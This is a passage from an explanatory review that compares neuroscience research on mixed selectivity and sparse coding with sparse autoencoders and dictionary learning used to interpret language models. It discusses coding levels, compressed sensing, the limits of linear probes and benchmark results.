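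The table gives the results for the period just before a new image could affect the neurons, when their activity reflected the previous trial.

| Area | Neurons | Variables in an abstract format | Average accuracy over all 35 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 629 | Context, reward | 0.70 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 414 | Context, reward, action | 0.75 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 335 | Context, reward, action | 0.74 |

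Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare, and the abstract formats did not depend especially on them. Average accuracy was also higher than an undistorted cube, the three-variable equivalent of the square, would allow. All three areas therefore had codes like the bent square, with some ability both to generalize and to separate arbitrary combinations.

Ordinary decoding would have missed some important differences in how well a readout carries over to other conditions. Right after an image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but a decoder trained on some conditions and tested on others performed at chance.

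Bernardi and colleagues also report that cross-condition performance for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower before errors in all three areas, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. This is weaker evidence that geometry matters than it seems, because ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points on average, and its uncertainty was about three times as large. The data therefore can't rule out a similar loss in both.

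Linear mixing may be especially helpful for generalization. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, recorded from four brain areas while pairs of macaques looked freely at each other and at objects. In the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a decoder for what a monkey was looking at worked across high and low levels of social engagement, and a decoder for engagement worked across faces and objects. Only these two areas had a significant share of linearly mixed neurons, and removing those neurons from the analysis made both decoders generalize less well.

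### How the code changes as a rule becomes familiar

The monkeys in these studies had learned their tasks before the recordings, so the results don't show how the codes developed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed two macaques from their first session with the color-and-shape rule described above. The researchers recorded 376 neurons during training, with a new sample in each session. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, and could end a trial by looking away. As they learned, they ended more of the trials that would bring no reward.

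The researchers compared the neurons with two models. In both, three numbers describe how strongly each neuron responds to color, to shape and to their XOR. In the random model, these numbers come from independent bell curves of equal width, so neurons mix the three in every possible way. In the minimal model, neurons respond strongly only to the XOR, which is all they need to predict the reward. The minimal model performs the task with the least total firing, and simulated networks converged to it when training penalized their activity.

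Early in learning, the neurons were close to the random model, and decoders could read color, shape and XOR. By the last of four stages, the neurons had moved toward the minimal model. Decoding got worse for color and shape but not for XOR, and the XOR decoder generalized much better across conditions. The neurons also carried less information about the width of the shapes, which never mattered for the reward.

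That last change might only reflect the monkey's expectation of a reward, since signals of that expectation could reach the prefrontal cortex and look like an abstract code for the rule. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore added two new colors, pink and khaki, which followed the same shape rules as the original pair. They measured activity after the color appeared but before the shape did, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. The relevant variable at that point was the context, meaning which of the two shape rules the color called for.

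At first, neurons that distinguished the contexts with the old colors did not do so consistently with the new ones (the correlation was −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colors worked much better on the other pair than it had before. Context was equally easy to decode throughout, so learning had rearranged the information without changing its amount.

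The evidence comes from only two animals and a fairly simple rule. The researchers also reanalyzed data from another task and found similar results, but they don't conclude that every code should become low-dimensional with practice. A code that no longer represents color and shape suits this rule but would be a poor starting point for learning a rule about color alone. The researchers suggest that animals that must switch between conflicting tasks may keep a high-dimensional code, which could explain why Rigotti and colleagues found that high dimensionality was associated with correct answers.

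### Does mixing make a code more reliable?

Mixing could also help when the task doesn't need a linear readout of combinations. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, asked how often noise would make a decoder mistake one stimulus for another. In their model, a stimulus has *K* features with *n* possible values each, and each neuron responds to one particular combination of *O* feature values. A code with *O* = 1 is pure, and one with *O* = *K* has a neuron for each complete stimulus.

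To compare codes fairly, they gave them equal energy, measured as the sum of the neurons' squared firing rates. The most important quantity is the distance between the two most similar response patterns, because those are the easiest to confuse. Its square, divided by the energy, is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}$$

so more mixing always moves the closest patterns farther apart. With two colors and two shapes, both the pure and the fully mixed code need four neurons. If the population's signal is four times as large as the noise in each neuron, their formula gives an error rate of about 4.5 percent for the pure code and 0.7 percent for the mixed one.

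With more features, the cost in neurons grows quickly. For six features with ten values each, the codes compare as follows.

| Order of mixing, *O* | Neurons | Active for one stimulus | Coding level | Δ²/*P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 6 (fully mixed) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 2 |

Once Johnston and colleagues included the energy needed to keep neurons alive, an intermediate amount of mixing was often best. All patterns in the fully mixed code are equally far apart, so when the decoder makes an error, it is as likely to choose a completely different stimulus as a similar one. The researchers point out that such a code may also be hard to learn and generalize from. Mixing also can't correct noise that enters the stimulus before the neurons encode it. When that noise could change a feature to any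 other value, some of the more mixed codes made more errors.

 

A different kind of mixing, however, can hurt decoding. In 2015 Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma analyzed populations in which each neuron's response to several objects in view is a combination of its responses to the separate objects. They found that some common forms of this mixing make the individual objects much harder to decode, often more so than a large increase in noise would, and that the effect grows with the number of objects.

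Suppose, for example, that two objects have strengths *a* and *b*, and that one neuron responds with 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* and another with 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*. To recover *a*, a readout must subtract twice the second response from three times the first, which amplifies the noise. If each neuron has independent noise of size 1, the estimate of *a* has noise of about 3.6, compared with 1 for a neuron that responds to *a* alone. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the noise is only 1.13. Orhan and Ma likewise found that mixing does less harm when neurons differ in how they weight the objects, or when their noise has the right kind of correlation.

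The two results are compatible, because mixing can help or hurt depending on how it changes the distances between response patterns. When every neuron averages two objects in nearly the same way, different patterns move closer together. The neurons that Johnston and colleagues describe respond to specific combinations, which moves the patterns farther apart.

### The same geometry at different coding levels

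In the table of codes with six features, the more mixed codes are also sparser, but Johnston and colleagues argue that their reliability comes from higher dimension rather than sparseness. Rotating all the response patterns together leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it can turn a code with one active neuron per stimulus into one in which almost every neuron is active.

The color-and-shape task has a simple version of this. Here are three codes for its four combinations:

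| What the neurons respond to | Coding level | Can a linear readout solve XOR? | Does a color readout trained on squares work on diamonds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue; green; square; diamond | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Blue; square; reward | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Each of the four combinations | 0.25 | Yes | No |

In the last two codes, any two combinations differ in exactly two neurons, so they are all equally far apart. If every neuron is equally noisy, an ideal linear readout does equally well with either code on every rule. The sparser code has less activity, with one active neuron rather than an average of 1.5, but each of its neurons stands for a combination, while the denser code has a neuron for each simple concept. The first two codes have the same coding level and equally simple neurons but support different tasks, so neither the coding level nor the clarity of single neurons is enough to tell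 what a linear readout can do.

The second code fails on diamonds even though one of its neurons signals blue perfectly. Among squares, blue always comes with a reward, so a readout trained only on squares gives the "blue" and "reward" neurons equal weight. A blue diamond activates only the "blue" neuron and a green diamond only the "reward" neuron, so the readout can't tell them apart. A person who knew what each neuron meant could read the "blue" one.

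## Which of these results apply to dictionaries trained on language models?

An SAE has much the same layout as an expansion layer in the brain. According to *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, one Purkinje cell in a cat receives signals from about 200,000 granule cells, which get theirs from about 7,000 mossy fibers. That is a 29-fold expansion, and the dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity* went up to 256-fold. In both systems, most units in the larger layer are inactive at any moment, and a linear readout can learn from the active ones.

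| Expansion layer | Dictionary | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer, such as mossy fibers | Activation vector | A probe can also read this layer directly |
| Granule cells or Kenyon cells | Latents | An SAE learns to rebuild its input, while most of the theory assumes random weights |
| Coding level | L0 divided by the number of latents | Researchers set L0, not the fraction |
| Downstream neuron | Probe or human reader | People read latents one at a time |
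| Neuronal noise | Variation in wording and context | Some of this variation carries meaning |

### A layer that learns to rebuild its input

SAEs come from sparse dictionary learning, not from models of the cerebellum. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that sparse dictionary learning looks for a few directions that add up to a given signal, which a random expansion does not do.

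Sparsity therefore has a different role in an SAE. A random layer gives each input exactly one pattern of activity at a given threshold. In a dictionary, many codes can rebuild the same activation vector, and sparsity selects one of them, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "blue" and "square" at right angles, and a third for "blue square" halfway between them. If a vector contains blue and square at strength 1 each, either the first two latents together or the third alone at strength 1.41 can rebuild it. A strict sparsity limit favors the third, even if the model stores the two concepts separately.

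The finding that sparser codes amplify noise more is the least likely to transfer, because Babadi and Sompolinsky found the reverse when the weights reflect the clusters in the input. An SAE's weights also reflect structure in its input, but it isn't given the cluster centers and may learn the wrong directions. Researchers therefore have to measure how much noise each dictionary amplifies.

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can still detect different things. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that each type of encoder suits concepts with a particular geometry. A JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, while a TopK latent is active in a wedge of directions where its pre-activation is among the *k* largest. On synthetic clusters, JumpReLU latents poorly detected a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the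 rest, and TopK had high reconstruction error on concepts that varied in more than *k* directions.

Noise also has only a loose counterpart in language models. A neuron's response to the same odor varies from trial to trial, but a language model normally produces the same activation vector each time it processes the same text. The closest equivalent is variation in wording and context. A monitor that detects threats can treat the many ways of wording a threat as noise around a cluster's center, but someone who wants to know whether the writer is joking needs the information in the wording. Babadi and Sompolinsky's model treats all variation within a cluster as noise, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct that variation too.

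### Easier to reach, but not new

An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector lacks. Granule cells can't add information to their inputs either. But a Purkinje cell receives those inputs only through the granule cells, so the useful comparison in the cerebellum is between a sparse granule layer and a dense one. A probe can read the raw activations directly, so a dictionary also has to be compared with the activations themselves, without any expansion.

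Sparse dictionaries usually lose some information. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a dictionary with 64 active latents out of 512,000, and notes that TopK destroys some information by setting nearly all latents to zero. However, the loss may not matter for a given purpose. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), latents predicted people's brain responses to language as accurately as the dense activations did. The latents also let researchers interpret what each part of the brain was responding to.

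The language model also does not use the latents in its own computation, because its later layers take the activation vector as input. In a brain, other neurons depend on the sparse code, so evolution or learning could have adjusted its coding level to suit them. A coding level measured in the fly is therefore weak evidence about what works for a fly, while the L0 of a published dictionary reflects only a choice by the people who trained it.

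### One latent at a time

A downstream neuron adds up thousands of inputs, none of which has to mean anything on its own. As the previous section explained, rotating a code can turn clear single-concept neurons into mixtures without changing what an ideal linear readout can learn. But a person reading a dictionary looks at the texts that activate one latent and tries to name what they have in common, and rotating the code would ruin this method. The theories of capacity, dimension and noise describe what a weighted sum can do, so they don't directly predict how readable the latents are.

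*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which Brian Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse code for words with a dense one. The two codes predicted people's behavior and brain scans about equally well, but the sparse code did better on a test of interpretability in which people have to spot the word that doesn't belong in a group. Precision was 92 percent for the sparse code and 46 percent for the dense one.

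### Counts and fractions

A dictionary with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200 has a coding level of 0.6 percent. An odor activates 5 to 10 percent of a fly's Kenyon cells, so the dictionary is roughly ten times as sparse. But the fly has only about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, so an odor activates 100 to 200 cells per side, which is nearly the same as the number of active latents in the dictionary.

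| Code | Units | Active | Coding level | Units that two unrelated patterns share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly Kenyon cells, one side | 2,000 | 100–200 | 5–10% | 5–20 |
| Dictionary | 32,768 | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Wider dictionary | 1,048,576 | 200 | 0.02% | 0.04 |

The results differ in whether they depend on the number of active features (L0) or on the fraction of the dictionary that is active. Chance overlap falls as the dictionary gets wider, even though L0 stays at 200, because the active fraction shrinks. L0 alone determines how many features can describe one token.

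Copying the fly's coding level of 5 to 10 percent would make little sense. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, it would require an L0 of about 1,600 to 3,300. Since 2,000 suitable directions are enough to reconstruct any 2,000-dimensional vector exactly, an L0 in that range would hardly constrain the reconstruction. With a million latents, a coding level of 10 percent would mean about 100,000 active at once.

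The kernel calculations in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* let the layer grow without limit while *f* stays fixed, but people who widen a dictionary often hold L0 fixed instead. A theoretical optimum for *f* would therefore correspond to a different L0 at every width.

The last column of the table also assumes that all units are equally likely to be active, but some latents fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses. If a dictionary had 20 latents that fired on nearly every token, any two tokens would share about 20 latents instead of 1.2.

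### The case for a shared principle

Some researchers think that sparse codes work for the same reasons in brains and artificial networks. Klindt and colleagues make the more mathematical case, starting from a theorem that Patrik Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. Under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss represents the variables behind the data linearly, so each variable has its own direction. To illustrate this, Klindt and colleagues added an image model's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's representation of a picture of both. They found the same additivity in other examples, but not in the raw pixels.

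Next they use compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If at most *K* of *n* features are active at once, a vector with *d* dimensions is enough to recover them with high probability when

$$d > c\,K\ln\!\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant. Leaving out the constant, 50 active features out of 16,000 need about 290 dimensions, and 50 out of a million need about 500. Doubling the number of active features to 100 out of 16,000 also takes about 500. The count therefore matters much more than the fraction, which appears only inside the logarithm. (*K* is a property of the model, so the formula gives no reason to lower a dictionary's L0.)

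Since nobody knows a model's true features, Klindt and colleagues propose evaluating the recovered features by how interpretable they are. This assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several.

None of these steps depends on the brain, so they would hold for language models even if neuroscientists had never found a sparse code. But the steps are not fully compatible. The theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are variables, while superposition means that it has fewer, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery because a single pass through a simple encoder is not enough to achieve it. They say that how sparse coding behaves under distribution shift is an open question.

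Pairings of concepts raise a further problem that no choice of L0 can fix. If a model represented "a blue triangle and a red square" by adding up directions for the two colors and two shapes, it would have the same vector for "a red triangle and a blue square". A dictionary could not recover which color went with which shape, because the vector would not contain that information. Models must therefore do more than add up simple concepts, at least when such pairings matter.

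Bricken's thesis makes the broader claim that sparsity is a unifying principle for brains and AI. One of its main pieces of evidence is that noise alone can make a network sparse. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons to rebuild small images, or features extracted from them, after adding random noise to the input. They did not penalize activity, yet fewer neurons were active as they added more noise. Without noise, the networks did not become sparse. At some noise levels, many neurons in the networks trained on raw pixels also developed receptive fields similar to those in the visual system.

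The reason is that these neurons output zero whenever their summed input is negative. A little noise can switch a neuron on by mistake if the sum is just below zero, but has no effect if the sum is far below zero. Training therefore pushes each neuron's sum well below zero for most inputs and well above zero for the few it specializes in. Training also makes the neurons' weights less alike, so that the same noise doesn't disturb many of them at once.

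Bricken and colleagues found a similar effect in small three-layer language models. They added noise before each layer's block of neurons for the first part of training, then removed it. In an ordinary model, 17, 18 and 30 percent of neurons were active in the three layers, compared with 6, 2 and 13 percent in a model trained with fairly strong noise. The sparser model predicted text about as well. The effect isn't universal. A convolutional image classifier lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images, and its sparsity came from neurons that had stopped firing altogether. Attention and some memory models also behave the opposite way, according to the thesis, averaging over more stored patterns as noise increases.

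This is direct evidence about artificial networks, so it doesn't need the analogy, but the further conclusion that brains are sparse mainly because of noise does need it. Any conclusion that a sparser dictionary is more robust would also need it, because the sparse units in these experiments are the network's own neurons, which learned to withstand noise. An SAE's latents describe an already trained model, and the usual loss doesn't reward them for staying the same when the input changes slightly.

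The thesis credits sparse codes with four benefits: efficiency, robustness, flexible learning and interpretability. Efficiency doesn't carry over, because a dictionary adds computation to a model that already runs without it. The evidence on flexible learning comes from networks that learn several tasks in a row, where sparse activity keeps new learning from overwriting old, so it would apply to dictionaries only by analogy. Research on SAEs directly supports the interpretability benefit, but sparse firing alone is not enough to produce it. The thesis reports an experiment in which Brian Chen trained models whose neurons usually fired alone and found that the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

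### Four predictions

The parts of the theory that still hold lead to four predictions about dictionaries. Some of them would also follow from the mathematics of sparse coding, so confirming those wouldn't necessarily support the comparison with brains.

**Dictionaries should be most useful at an intermediate sparsity for people and for probes limited to a few latents.** When L0 is very low, real features drop out, and when it approaches the number of dimensions, sparsity no longer helps to separate them. In a random layer, the peak in usefulness instead comes from a balance between dimension and noise. The prediction for dictionaries would be wrong if people or these limited probes did best at the highest or lowest L0. A probe with unlimited labels should keep improving as L0 rises, then level off near the accuracy of a probe on the raw activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also expect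 a peak, at the L0 that matches the number of features active in the model.

**The best sparsity should depend on the task.** The two accounts disagree on this. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, each set of activations has one correct L0, which should be best for every task that depends on finding the true features. The kernel theory instead predicts that a denser code will be better for answers that change gradually, such as how positive a review is, than for arbitrary categories. A fair test would keep the model, layer and dictionary width fixed and vary only L0. If performance on both kinds of task peaked at the same L0, that would count against the kernel theory. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) offers suggestive but less direct evidence, since the effect of dictionary width on probing accuracy varied between datasets. In the thesis's own sparse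 network, keeping very few neurons active helped with learning tasks in sequence but lowered accuracy on ordinary classification.

**Sparsity should help most when labels are few and the readout is simple.** Suppose one latent fires exactly when a concept is present. Twenty labeled examples, half of them positive, would be enough to find it among 32,768 latents. Even if all the others fired at random half the time, the chance that any of them matched all 20 labels would be about 3 percent. A probe on a raw vector with 2,000 dimensions, however, could fit any labeling of 20 examples. With thousands of labels, the dictionary's advantage should mostly disappear. This example favors the dictionary because it assumes a perfect latent and ignores the regularization that keeps ordinary probes from fitting arbitrary labels.

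The prediction would be wrong if dictionaries helped no more with 20 labels than with 20,000, or if they helped complex readers as much as simple ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) already seriously challenges it, finding no improvement over standard probing methods across several settings and more than 100 datasets. The theory also includes an exception for answers that change gradually, where a shortage of labels should favor a denser code.

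**More readable latents do not always give better readout.** One of Murphy's word codes was far more readable but no better at prediction. A more worrying case would be a dictionary with readable latents that reveal little about what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores, which measure how well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires, fail to separate trained models from ones with random weights. Latents can evidently score well by tracking patterns in the text itself.

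The prediction that readability and probing accuracy can diverge is the easiest to confirm, because one clear case is enough. The practical questions are how often they diverge and whether changing L0 causes it. If they rose and fell together across many dictionaries and tasks, researchers could safely use one as a guide to the other.

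## Can a linear probe reach every feature that a sparse code can recover?

A model can store a feature as a direction in its activations even when no linear probe can read it accurately. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate two claims that people often treat as one. A feature is linearly represented if the model multiplies the feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the result to the activation vector. It is linearly accessible if one fixed set of weights can recover that strength from the vector to within a small error.

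In the earlier example, the model represents three colors linearly, with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. To read red perfectly, a linear probe would have to ignore green and blue, so its weights would have to be at right angles to both, and no direction in the plane is. But if at most two colors are ever present together, a nonlinear method can recover all three. The activation vector then lies between the directions of the two colors present, so its angle reveals which two they are, and two equations give their strengths. The method is nonlinear because the right weights for red depend on whether green or blue is also present.

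Overlapping directions don't always cause this problem. Two features 60 degrees apart in a plane are both accessible, because a probe for the first can be at right angles to the second and still respond to the first. Garg and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, even features with nearly parallel directions can be accessible. The weights that read a feature can therefore differ greatly from the direction that represents it. This helps clear up confusion over whether an SAE latent's encoder weights or its decoder direction is the "true" feature. The two can differ and both be correct, because the encoder reads the feature and the decoder represents it.

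### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the theory behind the recovery formula in the previous section. Here *m* is the number of features in the model, and *k* is the largest number that can be active at once. (This *k* belongs to the model, unlike the *k* in TopK, which a researcher chooses.) If the feature directions are suitably random, exact recovery takes a number of dimensions of about

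$$d \approx k\log\frac{m}{k}$$

up to a constant factor. One method that achieves this considers all the codes that rebuild the activation vector exactly and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, the same quantity that the L1 penalty uses.

Recovery is possible because two different sparse codes rarely produce the same vector. Codes with *k* active features each can differ in at most 2*k* features. If no combination of 2*k* or fewer feature directions cancels to zero, different codes produce different vectors. Random directions almost always meet this condition once there are 2*k* dimensions, which is 200 for 100 active features. But with only 200 dimensions, finding the code could mean trying every set of 100 features, and a million features have about 10^442 such sets. More dimensions make a fast search possible and keep small errors in the vector from causing large errors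 in the recovered code.

The review *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis* (Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2012) discusses two uses of compressed sensing in neuroscience. Experimenters can use it to reconstruct high-dimensional data from limited measurements. Brains might also depend on it. For example, if activity in one region is sparse, far fewer long axons than the region has neurons could carry a random mixture of that activity to another region without losing information.

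### What linear reading costs

Linear probes need far more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that giving every feature an accurate linear probe requires at least about

$$d \approx \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, and that about *k*² log *m* are enough. Both formulas leave out constants that depend on the allowed error. The requirement now grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas in compressed sensing it grows slightly less than proportionally.

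*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. With the constants dropped, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical model width of 4,096 is therefore more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

The *k*² term comes from interference. When a probe reads a feature that is absent, each of the *k* active features still adds its overlap with the probe's weights to the output. In the worst case, all *k* overlaps have the same sign, so each has to be below ε/*k* to keep the total error below ε. The largest overlap among *m* random directions in *d* dimensions is about √(log *m*/*d*). Setting this equal to ε/*k* gives *d* ≈ *k*² log *m*/ε².

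The harder part is proving that no other arrangement of directions does much better than a random one. Garg and colleagues put the response of every probe to every feature in an *m*-by-*m* matrix. The diagonal entries have to be close to 1, but the matrix has at most *d* independent rows, so the other entries can't all be tiny. The same is true of the smaller matrix for any sufficiently large group of features, so each such group contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's probe. A theorem about graphs then shows that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to respond to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, and activating *k* of those features together makes the probe fail.

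The bound also holds when each probe only has to tell whether its feature is present, and when the probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. Each latent in an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder is a probe of this kind, so the encoder faces the same limit. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover TopK, where a latent's activity also depends on the other latents.)

These results cover the worst case. Interference is usually milder because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Suppose 100 of a million features are active at strength 1, and all directions are random. Each probe projects the vector onto its feature's direction, and the feature is classed as present if the result exceeds 0.5.

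| Dimensions | Typical interference | Absent features reported as present |
|---|---|---|
| 920 | 0.33 | about 65,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | none |

At 4,096 dimensions, each probe is wrong on fewer than one token in a thousand. But together the probes produce 690 false positives and 100 true positives on each token, so only about one positive in eight is correct. Probes can therefore look accurate when tested separately even when, together, they are poor at identifying which features are active.

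### One pass or many

A nonlinear method does better than a linear probe because it can correct for interference between features. The classical approach is to solve a small optimization problem for each input, as Olshausen and Field did with images. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses the FISTA algorithm, which starts with every latent at zero. It then calculates what the current code fails to reconstruct, adjusts each latent according to how well its direction matches that remainder, shrinks all the values slightly, and sets the smallest to zero. It repeats these steps a hundred times or more.

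Suppose, in the color example, that red has strength 0.3 and green has strength 1. In a single pass red reads 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so an encoder that clips negative values misses it, while green reads 0.85. Subtracting 0.85 of green from the vector removes most of the interference, and red reads about 0.23 in what remains. After four steps the estimates are 0.28 and 0.96, and they continue toward 0.3 and 1. (This leaves out the slight shrinking.)

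An SAE's encoder replaces the search with one pass through fixed weights. Researchers call this amortized inference, because the work of training is reused for all later inputs, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. Each FISTA step involves two multiplications by the dictionary, so 200 steps take about as much computation as 400 passes through an encoder. The encoder's drawback is that it can adapt to which features occurred together in its training data, whereas per-input inference with a fixed dictionary does not.

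It isn't obvious that people should want features that only a search can find. Bricken and colleagues worried that the language model itself can't access such features. The bound from Garg and colleagues makes this worry more precise, because a neuron in the next layer is also a linear probe with an activation function, so it can't reliably read a feature that isn't linearly accessible. But several later layers together might be able to, and someone overseeing a model may want to know about information that it holds but hasn't yet used.

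### Combinations that training left out

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares these methods on artificial data with known features. Each input was the sum of *k* active features, with strengths between 0 and 1, along random directions in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. When this feature was active, the other active features came from one half of the feature list in the training data and from the other half in the test data. A monitor faces a similar change if it is trained to detect a concept in emails and then has to detect it in computer code.

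A probe that was perfect in training can fail on new combinations of features. Suppose a probe for red learns only from mixtures of red and green. Its weights can cancel green exactly, so that its output equals the strength of red. But the same weights give −1 for blue at strength 1, so when red and blue are both present, each at strength 1, the output is 0.

The table shows accuracy on the new combinations, where guessing would be right half the time. Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the error.

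| Method | Source of the dictionary | How it finds the code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true feature directions | FISTA | about 0.97 |
| Classical dictionary learning, up to 500 features | Learned | FISTA | 0.92 |
| Linear probe, up to 500 features | None | Reads the vector directly | 0.83 |
| SAE | Learned | One pass | No consistent advantage over the probe |

The oracle's accuracy stayed near 0.97 from 50 features to 10,000, so the compressed vectors still contained the information. It recovered the features nearly perfectly once the vectors had roughly twice *k* ln(*m*/*k*) dimensions. At that rate, the example with a million features would need about 1,840 dimensions, still well below 4,096.

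More training data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. The test had 100 features, 10 of them active at once, in 47 dimensions. Recovery was scored as the average correlation between each true feature and its matched latent, so 1 would be perfect. Classical dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1. On new combinations of features, a classifier trained on the classical codes had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe, and every SAE did worse than the probe.

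A linear probe can do well on one labeled feature even when linear readouts recover the other features poorly. In the largest tests, the linear readout still ranked examples of the labeled feature well, scoring about 0.93, where chance is 0.5. But the average correlation between linear readouts and true strengths across all features had dropped to 0.07.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

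To find out which part of an SAE fails, the researchers kept each trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly raised the average correlation, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for classical dictionary learning. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck, because a better encoder can't make up for wrong directions in the dictionary.

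TopK is an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, 90 percent of its directions were close to true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87. TopK's encoder was weaker than its dictionary, since only about half of the latents it activated were correct. (In one of the paper's appendices, the encoder is still called the bottleneck in general.) With 5,000 features, TopK's directions were mostly wrong too, and only 3 percent of the latents it activated were correct.

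Another weakness of the evidence about larger sizes is that the researchers used 5,000 training examples at every size. With 5,000 features and 10 active at once, a typical feature was active in only about ten examples, which may be too few for any method to learn its direction. Classical dictionary learning also failed at this size. The test with more data used only 100 features, so it doesn't show whether SAEs would recover thousands of features given enough examples. The case against the learned dictionary is therefore strong for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs in these small simulations, but weaker for SAEs in general.

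### Small differences on real text

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers instead compared accuracy on eight text classification tasks, including identifying the topic of a news story and the sentiment of a product review. They trained one classifier on the raw activations, another on an SAE's latents and a third on codes from classical dictionary learning.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE | Classical dictionary learning |
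|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, classical dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six, but never by as much as two standard errors. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points. A corrigendum replaced the standard deviations in the paper's Gemma table with standard errors and added standard errors for the linear probe, but did not change the paper's conclusions.

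These tasks also don't test the main claim, because the training and test texts contain the same kinds of combinations. According to the paper, no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language. The results do show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 latents and loses less information than the SAE did. It is still unknown whether it works better than the SAE on unfamiliar combinations in real text.

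### When only one dictionary fits

The oracle works because it has the right dictionary. Researchers working on a real model have to learn one, which makes sense only if the activations determine a unique set of features. Two papers from October 2026 prove that they do under strong conditions.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study a network that learns to classify inputs whose labels depend on hidden variables, possibly only through a smaller number of mixtures of them. They prove that if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are mixtures, the best possible representation is linear in the variables, apart from any part that doesn't affect the output. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear and distorts the variables.

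This narrows the gap in the earlier argument by Klindt and colleagues, which relied on a theorem that doesn't allow for superposition. The new theorem only requires the number of dimensions to match the number of mixtures, so there can be many more variables than dimensions.

Sparsity can make the variables separable. If at most *k* are active at once, and no combination of 2*k* or fewer of their directions cancels out, every representation has exactly one explanation with at most *k* active variables. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" in a single plane doesn't meet the second condition if two latents can be active at once, because any three directions in a plane can be combined so that they cancel out.

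Learning the directions is harder than using them. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, supervised sparse inference recovered the variables almost perfectly at every *k* they tried, while a linear decoder explained only a share of the variation roughly equal to the number of mixtures divided by the number of variables. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and did considerably worse when more were active. This agrees with the contrast between the oracle and the learned dictionaries, although the two results come from different research designs. Zhou and Klindt point out that real data may not come from a sparse set of true variables.

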